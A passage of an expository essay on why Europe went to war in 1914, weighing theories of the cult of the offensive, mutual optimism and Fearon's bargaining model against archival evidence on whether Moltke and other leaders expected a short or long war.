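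Both men had the Cold War in mind, and the title of their exchange refers to counterforce, the use of nuclear weapons against an enemy's military forces. Snyder worried that Soviet generals were developing an offensive doctrine of their own. Sagan thought the United States needed counterforce weapons to make its promises to its European allies credible. The lessons each man drew from 1914 therefore supported a position in a dispute of his own time, which is a reason to check them carefully against the Russian and German records.

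### Trachtenberg's doubts about inadvertent war

Snyder and Sagan both think the war plans, once adopted, left politicians little room for manoeuvre. Popular histories go further and blame railway timetables for the war itself, as Taylor did. The historian Marc Trachtenberg questions that story in his essay for *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017).

He argues that Russian leaders knew what they were risking. They approved preliminary military measures on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret, which would have been pointless if they had thought the measures harmless. They understood that Germany's plan depended on Russia's slowness and that German generals could not wait while Russia prepared. On 30 July the French urged them to say that they were slowing their preparations while continuing as before. General Dobrorolsky, head of the Russian army's mobilisation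 section, later wrote that war was "already a decided thing" after the meeting of 24 July, though Trachtenberg thinks this may be too strong.

Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, but objects that they began only because of the military threat. Bethmann Hollweg had assumed for days that Russia was bluffing. After he learned that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria-Hungary, he telegraphed Vienna at 3 a.m. on 30 July, insisting on a negotiated solution. A threat strong enough to make a rival negotiate can also persuade him that war is coming, and no government could know in advance which effect would be stronger.

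Snyder's theory is compatible with this criticism, since organisational bias could have shaped the plans even if ministers knew how dangerous the plans were. The criticism is a bigger problem for Van Evera's claim that Russian ministers did not realise German mobilisation meant war. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, also does not fit a simple picture of generals carried away by their own doctrine. In July he took a hard line in official meetings while quietly making sure that Sazonov knew how weak the army was.

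### Telling organisational bias from alliance need

If allies' needs drove changes in doctrine, those changes should have followed changes in the alliances. Germany had been bound to Austria-Hungary since 1879, yet in 1890 the elder Moltke still proposed to divide the army evenly between east and west and stand on the defensive. The decisive change came a year later with a new chief of staff, which supports Snyder's case. Russia is harder to judge. It adopted a defensive plan sixteen years after allying with France, so the alliance alone did not make it attack. But when it turned to the offensive in 1912, it was holding closer staff talks with the French, its army was recovering its strength, and its generals were quarrelling.

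Countries with only one of the two causes are more informative. Neutral Belgium had no ally to rescue, yet some of its officers wanted to attack. Their views suggest that soldiers can favour the offensive without an alliance, though these officers did not set Belgian policy. France in the 1930s had exposed allies but a defensive doctrine. Sagan uses that case to show the disadvantages a defensive doctrine can have, but it also shows that an ally's need does not automatically produce an offensive plan.

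For Russia, the most useful evidence would be staff papers from 1910 to 1912 on a limited attack, just large enough to hold German divisions in the east. Sagan's explanation is better if the planners rejected this attack because France insisted on a larger one, and Snyder's is better if they rejected it because neither Danilov nor Alekseev would give up his own offensive.

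## Blainey's case that wars begin in shared optimism

Van Evera and Snyder tried to explain why soldiers and politicians put too much faith in attack. In *The Causes of War*, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey (1988) looked instead at both sides' expectations, and concluded that wars usually begin when each side thinks it will do better by fighting than by negotiating. Political scientists call these incompatible expectations mutual optimism. Expecting a short war is part of this optimism, because a government that expects to win within weeks also expects small losses.

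The book grew out of lectures at the University of Melbourne, where Blainey was professor of economic history during the Vietnam War. According to Rationale's *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace*, he agreed to teach his students about the causes of war if they could discuss every war except that one. The first edition appeared in 1973, followed by others in 1977, 1988 and 2025. The latest includes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. His evidence covers three centuries of wars, starting in 1700.

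Blainey treats war as the result of failed bargaining. If two governments agree on which of them is stronger, the weaker gives way. If they disagree, each demands more than the other will concede, and one of them may fight to get it. The fighting then shows which is stronger. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, borrows Blainey's phrase "the stinging ice of reality" to explain why most wars end while both armies can still fight. By then, the two sides agree on their relative strength.

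Blainey also thought the likelihood of war depended on how long each side expected it to last, not only on whether it expected to win. He thought war very likely when both sides expect to win easily. In a passage quoted in a review for the Hoover Institution, he called war unlikely if they expect victory "only after long fighting". Two governments that were both sure of eventually winning might therefore still settle if they expected the war to take years.

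### What makes governments optimistic

Blainey lists seven influences on these expectations. Governments consider their military strength where they would have to fight, the likely actions of outside powers, how united each country is, and whether their own economy can sustain the kind of war they have in mind. Their expectations also depend on memories of suffering in earlier wars, on nationalism and ideology, and on the personality of their leaders. General staffs had expert knowledge of only the first of these influences, so Blainey's explanation covers much more than the army offices that Snyder studied.

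Some of Blainey's conclusions contradict popular theories. He found that wars were more likely when governments were optimistic about an economic recovery. He also rejected the idea that rulers start wars to distract their people from trouble at home, because a divided country gives its leaders less reason for confidence. A well-known example of that idea is the remark attributed to the Russian interior minister Vyacheslav Plehve in 1904, that Russia needed "a little victorious war" to hold back revolution. According to *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the fourth edition of Blainey's book, Blainey finds this example does not stand up.

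In one of Blainey's cases, the French army went to war with Prussia in 1870 so sure of advancing that it gave its officers maps of Prussia but none of France. It was soon fighting on French soil. Van Evera points out in *Causes of War* (1999) that the French also had false hopes of help from Austria-Hungary and Italy. This was a mistake about the second of Blainey's seven influences, the behaviour of outside powers.

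When revolutionary France went to war with Austria and Prussia in 1792, both sides were optimistic. French revolutionaries thought the two monarchies were close to collapse. Their enemies could not imagine an army of citizens beating professionals, and one Prussian leader advised officers not to buy too many horses because "the comedy will not last long".

Blainey reads 1914 in the same way. He denies that any war is accidental and writes that "what is often unintended is the length and bloodiness of the war". On this view, Europe's leaders chose to fight but expected a much smaller war. He quotes Bethmann Hollweg, who said Germany's rapid growth had led many people into "the temptation of overestimating our enormous forces".

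Van Evera collects similar remarks from both alliances. Some Russian officers boasted that they would be in Berlin in six weeks, and the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. Van Evera took several of the German and Russian remarks from Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August*. On 31 July, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the Prussian general staff counted on conquering France in four weeks. His report is better evidence because he was informing his own government and had no troops or parliament to rally.

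### Fearon's bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so they ought to prefer a peaceful division that reflects their chances of winning. Fearon asked why they don't agree on one.

In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. A therefore expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and will accept any larger share in peace. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it will accept any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between these two limits form the bargaining range, which both sides prefer to fighting. The range is as wide as the two costs added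 together, so some deal always exists if both sides know *p*. (Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling.)

He illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

The range of acceptable deals can vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the prize is 100 and each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. If each expects war to cost it 10, each values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and will not accept less in a deal. Together they demand 120, which exceeds the prize, so no deal exists. If each expects a cost of 30, each will accept 40. Together they now demand 80, and both would accept any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

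The two sides are equally confident of winning in both cases, and only the expected cost has changed. A belief that the war will be short, with low costs, can therefore by itself rule out a peaceful settlement. The threshold in this example is an expected combined cost of 40, because the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 1.4, so together they expect to gain 40 more than the prize is worth.

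A short-war illusion can eliminate the range of settlements both sides would accept only if they already disagree about who would win. If they agree, expecting smaller losses from war only narrows that range. For example, if each put its chance of winning at 0.5 and its expected losses from fighting at just 1 out of 100, they could still agree on any split between 49–51 and 51–49.

The model also measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will therefore give the same losses less weight, which is one way belief in easy conquest could make a settlement harder to find.

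Fearon was not satisfied with Blainey's account of why the two sides disagree. Blainey attributed much of the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", which makes war a product of irrationality. Fearon wanted to know whether rational leaders on both sides could also be optimistic. Under his strict definition of rationality, people with the same information reach the same estimate, so if these leaders disagree, each side must know something the other does not. Both would gain by sharing what they know, so a full explanation must include what stops them.

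He answers that governments have reasons to mislead each other. They may exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep a military advantage. In February 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but if they had told the Russians this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

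The July crisis had a similar problem. On 21 July 1914 Sazonov warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Jagow had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect. Secret war plans made it even harder for governments to be honest. If Germany had told its rivals about the planned attack on Liège, they might have thought less of their own chances, but the Belgians would also have reinforced the town.

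Fearon's second explanation for war does not depend on optimism. In his account of preventive war, a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may distrust any settlement.

### Whether two rational opponents can both be optimistic

Even if each side has secret information, it should learn something from its rival's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007) based an objection to Blainey on this point in *Mutual Optimism and War* and illustrated it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They decide whether to bet on having the higher number. If both agree to play, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

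Alice and Bob will never both agree to play. Judging only by her own roll, Alice should play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob will reason the same way, so his agreement to play means he has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, she can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob will decline with a 4 too, so anyone still playing has a 5 or a 6, and a 5 is no longer good enough. That leaves only a pair of sixes, and those players would decline too because they would tie and lose the fee.

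Fey and Ramsay proved a general version of this result. If either side can choose a settlement instead of war, mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to fight. A general who learns that the enemy is also eager to fight should conclude that he has overrated himself or underrated the enemy. Fey and Ramsay extended the result to some leaders who reason imperfectly, such as those who take information at face value.

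Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this model allows a state to impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. They preferred a model in which one state makes an offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. A generous offer satisfies either kind of rival. A low offer lets the state keep much more if the rival is weak but leads to war if the rival is strong.

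The expected cost of war also matters. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, and that a strong rival would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. If war costs each side 10, a strong rival will accept 60 and a weak one 20. If the first state offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if the rival is weak and expects 20 from war if the rival is strong. When the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer averages 50, so a rational state makes it and risks war. If war costs each side 30, a strong rival will accept 40, which leaves the first state with 60. A weak rival would accept 0, but offering 0 still averages only 50, so the state offers 40 and there is no war.

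Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic if it is confident enough of the rival's weakness to make the low offer, and they call the rival optimistic if it is strong. By these definitions, war happens in their model if and only if both are optimistic. But the definitions are broad in a way that favors Blainey's claim. In the example where war does little damage, the first state would count as optimistic even if it thought its rival more likely to be strong than weak. It would be taking a calculated risk, which is rather different from the moods Blainey described.

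Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then argued that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The dispute is partly about what should count as optimism. But the dice game still raises a question about 1914. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, Russia's readiness to fight should have worried the Germans, yet both the French and the Germans celebrated when Russia ordered general mobilisation.

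Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, suggests how two rational states can both remain optimistic as they go to war. A state may fight because it expects to win, or because it cares so much about the issue that it will accept poor odds. Its enemy cannot tell which, and so learns little about the balance of power from its willingness to fight. Debs thinks Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war anyway. If he is right, Russia in 1914 is a poor example of mutual optimism.

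### Looking for optimism where there was no war

Historians studying how a war began usually know who lost, and they can nearly always find a general on the losing side who had promised victory. Such promises do not show that optimism causes war, because generals may also make them in crises that end peacefully. Blainey himself complained that "miscalculation" describes the start of a war without explaining it, since at least one side always miscalculates. The same complaint applies to optimism if the main evidence for it is that a country fought and lost.

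Van Evera examined thirty wars, from ancient Greece to the Persian Gulf in 1991, and found some false optimism about military strength before every major war since 1740. He calls such optimism nearly necessary for war. The weakness of his survey is that it includes no crises that ended in peace, and he admits that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime. He relies instead on a general reading of history and on examples of governments overrating their rivals in peacetime, such as Britain's three naval panics between 1847 and 1861 and the American fear of a Soviet lead in bombers in the 1950s.

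A proper test of Blainey's claim would compare what leaders privately expected in crises that led to war and in similar crises that did not. The Bosnian crisis of 1908-09 supports Blainey, because Russia knew it was weak and gave way, but one case cannot show how common the pattern is.

Experiments can avoid the problem, because researchers see the players who keep the peace as well as those who attack. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues reported on simulated crises in which players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This supports a link between optimism and aggression in individuals, though volunteers in a game risk far less than a cabinet does and have no general staff to advise them.

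*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 study that used a computer model of conflict, cites psychological research finding that most people exaggerate their abilities and their control over events. Groups and states appear to make the bias worse. But a bias that nearly everyone has all the time cannot explain why Europe's powers fought in 1914 and not in 1911. Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that if uncertainty produces wars, explaining a particular one is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

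The evidence from 1914 has also become less secure. Debs observes that leaders have political reasons to predict a quick victory, since doing so helps motivate their troops and protect their honour. Their public forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what they believed. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, writes that recent historians have overturned the old view that political and military elites held a short-war illusion. If those elites privately expected a long and costly war, Fearon's arithmetic weakens Blainey's case, because high expected costs leave more room for a settlement. Fear of Russia's growing strength would then explain Germany's decision better than hope of an easy victory.

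## The case that planners expected a long war and gambled

The idea that most people in 1914 expected a short war predates the term "short-war illusion", and Morgan-Owen quotes the historian Bernadotte Schmitt expressing it in 1958. Farrar's work in the early 1970s helped make it the standard view. His book *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) follows German policy through the first five months of the war. Its first part, which runs to October, describes how events tested the assumption of a quick victory. In Farrar's account, the illusion collapsed in November and December. Van Evera cites an earlier article by Farrar in the first footnote of *The Cult of the Offensive*, so the two explanations share some of their evidence.

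While Farrar studied what German leaders did once the war had begun, Stig Förster examined the General Staff's thinking from 1871 onward and found that leading officers had privately expected a long war. He made this case in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995), subtitled a "metacritique of a myth", and again in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999). If he is right, historians have to explain why these officers were still willing to fight. Förster's explanation is partly social. The generals' "elevated position in German society" depended on their claim that they could win wars, so they could hardly admit that war no longer offered Germany a way out of its difficulties.

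Herwig (2002), in *Germany and the short-war illusion*, reached similar conclusions and wrote that they implied a "much darker side to Berlin's decision for war". A general who recommends war while expecting years of slaughter is much harder to excuse than one who wrongly expects to win in six weeks.

### Expecting, hoping and planning

Germany's war plans can't establish whether its generals expected a short war. An army might plan a quick campaign because its officers expect a short war, or because they merely hope for one. It might also plan only for a short war because they think they would lose a long one.

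Suppose a German general thinks an immediate attack on France has a 30 per cent chance of winning the war quickly. If the attack fails, a long war follows, which he thinks Germany has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Attacking gives Germany an overall chance of victory of 30 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 70, or 37 per cent. If Germany defends instead, it faces a long war from the start, which he thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning. He therefore prefers to attack, although he thinks the war will probably be long.

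A planner who thinks Russia is getting stronger would rather fight now than later. If the chance of quick success falls to 10 per cent in three years, the same attack will then offer only a 19 per cent chance of victory.

This general has no illusions, but his plan might look exactly like that of an officer who was sure the war would be over by autumn. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why he would choose a 37 per cent chance of victory over peace. To make that choice, he must believe that war is coming anyway, or badly want something that only war can bring.

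### What the younger Moltke told his colleagues

The younger Moltke is the most important witness, but his son burned most of his papers in 1945 as the Russians reached Berlin, according to Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*. Moltke's widow had published a selection of his letters and memoirs in 1922, when Germans were arguing fiercely over who was to blame for the war. She edited it so heavily that Mombauer calls it thoroughly unreliable. Moltke's best-known warning, to the Kaiser that no single battle would settle a war with France, comes from this collection. What he wrote to other officials and what they recorded him saying are safer evidence.

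*The Moltke Plan* (Mombauer 2014) quotes several of these documents. In 1909 Moltke told the Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that Germany's main aim must be a speedy decision, which would "hardly be possible against Russia". In December 1911 he wrote that France had no large reserves of men and, once beaten in the first great battles, would "hardly be able to continue with a long war", whereas Russia could retreat into its interior and drag the war out indefinitely. A year later he told the chancellor that "a speedy decision can be hoped for" against France, while an invasion of Russia would have no foreseeable end.

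These statements suggest that the question of whether Moltke expected a short or a long war is too simple, because Germany would be fighting two enemies. He hoped to beat France quickly but thought nobody could beat Russia quickly. He could therefore sincerely predict a long war and still plan to be in Paris within weeks. The 1911 document goes beyond hope by giving a reason to think France would collapse, but the reason was poor, since France had fought on for months after Sedan.

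His hopes may have rested partly on bad information. According to *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*, reports from German military attachés in Paris strongly influenced him and led him to underestimate the French army, a crucial mistake.

Moltke's remark "the sooner, the better" concerns the timing of a war and contains no forecast of its length. He made it on 8 December 1912, at a meeting between the Kaiser and his senior commanders. The German ambassador in London had just reported that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, a diary entry by Admiral Müller, who attended, records that Moltke called war inevitable. Tirpitz wanted to postpone it for eighteen months. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

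Historians who think Germany planned the war well in advance have emphasized this meeting. But Müller complained that it produced almost no results, and that Moltke had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to provoke Russia or France with an ultimatum.

The foreign secretary, Jagow, noted a conversation a few months before the war in which Moltke said that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war, according to a German text from Förster's work reprinted by LZT Thüringen, a state agency for civic education. He suggested that Jagow direct his policy towards bringing one about soon. The phrase "more or less" suggests that Moltke did not expect an easy victory. This fits the example above of a general who dislikes his odds and thinks they will only get worse.

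In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum he sent to Bethmann Hollweg on 29 July 1914, Moltke predicted a war that would "destroy, for decades to come, almost all of European civilization". He then complained that Germany's military situation was becoming less favourable by the day and pressed the chancellor to find out quickly whether Russia and France would fight. Generals don't usually argue for war by predicting the ruin of civilisation, so he probably meant it. But he didn't say in the memorandum how long the fighting would last, and German officers who expected a short war also thought it would be terribly destructive.

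A week later Moltke explained to the Bavarian envoy, Count Lerchenfeld, why he had refused to keep Britain neutral by sparing Belgium. He said that attacking France directly across the German frontier would have cost the army three months and given Russia too great a head start. He called going through Belgium "the only way to victory". This is the clearest case of an officer planning for a quick campaign because he thought the alternative was defeat.

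### The Dutch "windpipe"

In Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905, the German right wing was to march through the southern Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands. He explained in 1911 that the country could serve Germany as "a windpipe so that we can breathe". If Britain blockaded German ports, goods could still come in through neutral Dutch ones. This access mattered only if the war lasted long enough for a blockade to hurt Germany.

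The change made the opening attack more dangerous. The right wing now had to squeeze through a narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, and could not get through unless German troops first took Liège by surprise. According to a 1923 newspaper report on Moltke's published papers, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, officers practised on the spot at night so that they could guide the attacking columns along five roads out of sight of the forts. Moltke accepted this risk at the start of the campaign so that Germany would have a better chance of surviving if the campaign failed.

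Moltke's decision to spare the Dutch is often cited to show that he did not expect a short war, and 1914-1918-Online's article on German planning says so outright. That is a little too strong, because the decision shows only that he took a long war seriously, not how likely he thought it was. He also had other reasons for it. A hostile Netherlands would have drawn troops away from the right wing. If Britain went to war over Belgium's neutrality, it would have to respect Dutch neutrality too, and so could not land an army on the Dutch coast. Mombauer, however, thinks fear of a blockade mattered most.

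His dealings with the Prussian War Ministry are stronger evidence, because he put effort and influence into them. He tried to have Germany build up long-term stocks, but the ministry prevented this. From the end of 1912, influenced by his subordinate Erich Ludendorff, he demanded a much larger army. Russia's rearmament was his main reason, but he also expected a war of attrition in which the ability to mobilise all the country's resources would be decisive.

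### Officers who did expect a short war

In the same 1914-1918-Online article, *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, Stein (2021) agrees with Förster that the German plan grew out of a wish to avoid a long war of attrition. But he also finds that belief in a short war was widespread. Schlieffen was convinced that Germany could beat France within a few weeks, and his pupils on the General Staff agreed. So did many in the War Ministry, who assumed that the side that lost the opening battles would give up. According to Stein, Moltke and two of the leading military writers of the time, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, did not share this belief.

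Förster's evidence therefore shows that the army was divided, partly between offices. The General Staff wrote the war plans, but in peacetime it had little say over the army's size or what it bought. Those decisions belonged to the War Ministry, which answered to the chancellor. If Moltke, the chief of staff, foresaw a long war but the ministry was full of optimists, Germany could have gone to war with supplies for only a short campaign.

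Stein found no dispute among German military leaders about the need for a strong offensive, whether they expected a short war or a long one. Goltz warned as early as 1883 that a future war would require the full mobilisation of the people. An officer who believed this might have felt a more urgent need to attack than a colleague who thought the war would end soon anyway. The short-war illusion and the cult of the offensive are therefore separate beliefs, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

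### Lieber's attack on the cult of the offensive

In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, the political scientist Lieber (2007) drew the boldest conclusion from this research. He was writing for colleagues whose theories depended heavily on 1914. Many of them had used the war to illustrate the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its neighbours feel less safe. In their view, Germany was frightened, misjudged modern weapons and lost control of events.

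Lieber argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", provoking it in order to dominate the continent and knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory of the kind historians call the Schlieffen Plan (some have disputed that such a plan existed). They understood modern war, they did not lose control of the crisis, and their reason for attacking was not fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, there was no cult of the offensive to explain, at least in Germany, the country that mattered most.

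The evidence supports Lieber's account of Moltke's pessimism, and records from 1912 and 1914 show that Moltke preferred fighting to waiting. The documents support Lieber's other claims less well. In his letters, Moltke described a plan for a quick victory over France and gave reasons for expecting one. In his memorandum of 29 July, he warned that Germany's neighbours would soon be able to mobilise faster than Germany could. He may have exaggerated to persuade a hesitant chancellor, but he evidently thought the argument would work.

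The same papers give two accounts of what Germany wanted. Mombauer thinks German leaders consciously risked war to improve Germany's deteriorating position among its neighbours. She also writes that Germany had been seeking to dominate Europe and eventually the world. A government might fight for either reason, or both, while expecting a long war. So even if historians agreed about what Moltke expected, they would not know whether he gambled out of ambition or fear.

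To refute Van Evera's version of the cult, private papers would have to show that German leaders expected attacks by either side to end in stalemate. But in November 1911 General Bruno von Mudra wrote to Moltke from eastern Germany that the army must defeat France before strong Russian forces crossed the Oder, which flows within about 80 kilometres of Berlin. Mudra did not expect an easy war, but he thought a Russian army might advance deep into Germany within a single campaign. During the war, the Russians never got near the Oder.

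Snyder replied to Lieber a year later, and *International Security* published the reply and Lieber's answer as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). The dispute was also about defensive realism, which holds that states mostly want security and that aggression usually leaves them less safe. Defensive realists therefore have to explain why a great power would start a ruinous war. They can point to a mistaken faith in attack, but that explanation fails if, as Lieber argues, German leaders knew how ruinous the war could be and chose it for what they could win.

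The new evidence challenges Snyder's theory less than Van Evera's. Moltke only partly fits Snyder's claim that planners who need a quick victory come to believe in one, because he continued to doubt it. But Förster's explanation that the generals had to keep promising victory to preserve their standing is very close to Snyder's argument about the interests of armies, since officers can defend those interests without believing everything they say.

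Lieber's strongest point holds despite these objections. By Fearon's reasoning, the German leaders who expected the worst should have been the most willing to settle, yet they did not. If optimism about the length of the war made Germany's leaders fight, Moltke, who expected a long one, should have argued for peace.

### Governments outside Germany

Morgan-Owen extends the revisionist argument to the other powers and concludes that there was no consensus about a short war among military or political leaders on any side. Almost every soldier thought that seizing the initiative was essential, and Morgan-Owen thinks historians have mistaken this belief for an expectation of quick victory. Foch, for example, praised the offensive but also wrote that modern wars would absorb all the nation's resources.

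His best evidence comes from Britain, whose army was too small to decide anything in 1914. Its first task was to prevent a repeat of France's defeat in 1870. The government then began to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, with remarkably little political argument. The decision made no sense if ministers thought the fighting would end before the new troops arrived. (Lord Kitchener, the war minister, usually gets the credit for this foresight.)

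The government also steadied the stock market, extended war-risk insurance to shipping and bought up foodstuffs such as sugar to prevent shortages. Morgan-Owen reads these steps as attempts to keep trade, prices and employment stable through a long war. By themselves they are fairly weak evidence that the government expected one, since any government facing a financial panic might have done the same in a three-month war. But the Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping and began using it to supply Britain's allies as well, which is harder to explain as a response to financial panic.

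Naval orders give a rough indication of how long a war the Admiralty expected. On 15 August 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked the cabinet for more destroyers and submarines. Shipyards could not start on some of them until between September and December, and none would enter service before the middle of 1915. Churchill also wanted to continue building larger ships, and to review the whole position "after the first six months of war". The Admiralty was therefore preparing for a war of at least a year rather than "weeks or months", but the orders do not show that it expected the war to last until 1918.

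Britain took all these measures after deciding to fight, so they show what ministers thought in mid-August, not necessarily what they had thought in July. Britain's navy, credit and overseas empire also made it the power best placed to benefit from a long war.

Opinion was more mixed among Britain's allies. Russian debates before the war were fatalistic in tone, and participants thought that both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war, even though the plans aimed for a swift decision. But Morgan-Owen also notes that some people in France and Russia expected British sea power to end the war within four months by cutting Germany off from overseas trade. Their expectation of a short war did not depend on faith in the offensive on land. His survey makes a strong case that there was no consensus, but many individuals may still have expected a short war.

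The Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all entered the war after the fighting had shown how destructive it was, because they judged that necessity or opportunity outweighed the danger. After the Marne, their leaders can't have expected the quick victory that Schlieffen had expected in 1905. Some may have hoped that their own entry would tip the balance quickly, but their decisions show that governments could choose this war without the illusions of August 1914.

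### "Over by Christmas"

Most accounts of public opinion rely on the phrase "over by Christmas", which Morgan-Owen traces to British recruiting in the late summer and autumn of 1914. People used it to criticise men who had not yet enlisted. Some new soldiers worried that the war would end before they finished training, and talk of a short war also helped people cope. The rush to enlist in Britain came almost a month after the declaration of war.

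Historians have also grown sceptical of accounts of cheering crowds. Many of the people in the streets had come for news, and about 750,000 members and supporters of Germany's Social Democratic Party joined protests against war in the last days of July. Years of war scares that ended peacefully had led many Europeans to expect that diplomats would find a way out. *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* describes a widespread feeling that a great war would be apocalyptic and therefore unlikely.

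## Who forecast a long war before 1914, and what they got right

The younger Moltke mostly confided his doubts about a short war to colleagues. Others had published theirs decades earlier, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand carried some of these warnings. The best known came from Friedrich Engels, the elder Moltke and the Warsaw banker Jan (also Ivan or Jean) Bloch. Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister in August 1914, made a similar forecast once the war had begun. All four expected the fighting to last for years, though for different reasons, and some of their other predictions were badly wrong.

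### Engels in 1887

Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, forecast a long war in December 1887 in his *Introduction to Sigismund Borkheim's Pamphlet, In Memory of the German Blood-and-Thunder Patriots*. He thought any war Germany now fought would be a world war. Eight to ten million soldiers would strip Europe "barer than a swarm of locusts", doing as much damage in three or four years as the Thirty Years' War had done. Famine, disease and bankruptcy would follow, and crowns would "roll into the gutters by the dozen".

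He came closer than anyone else on the war's length, which was four years and three months. The emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their thrones, as did the kings and princes of the German states, so "by the dozen" was about right. His estimate of the number of soldiers was far too low if he meant everyone who would serve, since France and its colonies alone called up more than eight million.

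Engels said that nobody could foresee who would win, and that the only absolutely certain result was general exhaustion and the conditions for the working class's eventual victory. Lenin (1918), in *Prophetic Words*, praised the passage as "scientific prophecy", but admitted that some of it had turned out differently. Lenin expected more advanced countries to follow Russia into socialist revolution, but they did not. Engels was therefore least reliable about the result he considered certain. His estimate of the war's length was nearly right, but he gave no argument for it.

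### The elder Moltke in 1890

On 14 May 1890 the elder Moltke, aged eighty-nine, spoke in the German parliament, the Reichstag, in favour of enlarging the army. He said nobody could tell how long the next war would last, and that it might be another Seven Years' War or even a Thirty Years' War. The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag* reported his reasoning that week. He argued that the great powers were so heavily armed that one or two campaigns could not force any of them to admit defeat and accept hard terms, and that even a badly beaten power might recover in a year or so and fight again.

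The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning* connects Moltke's warnings to what he saw in France in the months after Sedan, when French volunteers and irregulars kept fighting although Germany had captured their emperor and his army. Moltke concluded that an invader now had to overcome a whole people.

His reasoning held up very well in 1914. By mid-September, France had lost the battles on its frontier, Russia had lost an army at Tannenberg, Austria-Hungary had lost in Galicia and Germany had lost on the Marne. Under the assumptions of most war plans, at least one of them should have asked for peace, but all four kept fighting.

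His figures were less accurate, since the war was shorter than either. But he offered them only as possibilities, which are hard to prove wrong. He firmly predicted only that one or two campaigns would not be enough.

The Spectator called Moltke's forecast the most appalling prediction yet made about the next war, because people had come to hope that wars between whole nations, however bloody, would at least be short. But his speech did not discourage preparations for war. Moltke argued that the better Germany was armed, the longer it might keep the peace, and the government wanted 18,000 more recruits a year. *Von Moltke*, a Waikato Times article that printed a long extract in New Zealand that August, reported that people said the speech had ensured the army bill would pass.

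### Bloch's reasoning

Bloch made his fortune in railways and banking, then spent eight years studying what a war between great powers would be like. He published six volumes in Russian in 1898, and the last appeared in English the following year as *Is War Now Impossible?*, with a long interview by the journalist W. T. Stead.

Bloch began with the rifle. In 1870 a soldier shooting at a distant target had to aim high, so his bullet passed over the heads of most men in between. The new rifles fired almost flat, and a bullet could hit anyone in its path for 660 yards. Soldiers could also fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and smokeless powder kept them hidden. He quoted a French estimate from 1891 that artillery had become twelve to fifteen times as powerful since 1870, and he thought the newest guns were twice as powerful again.

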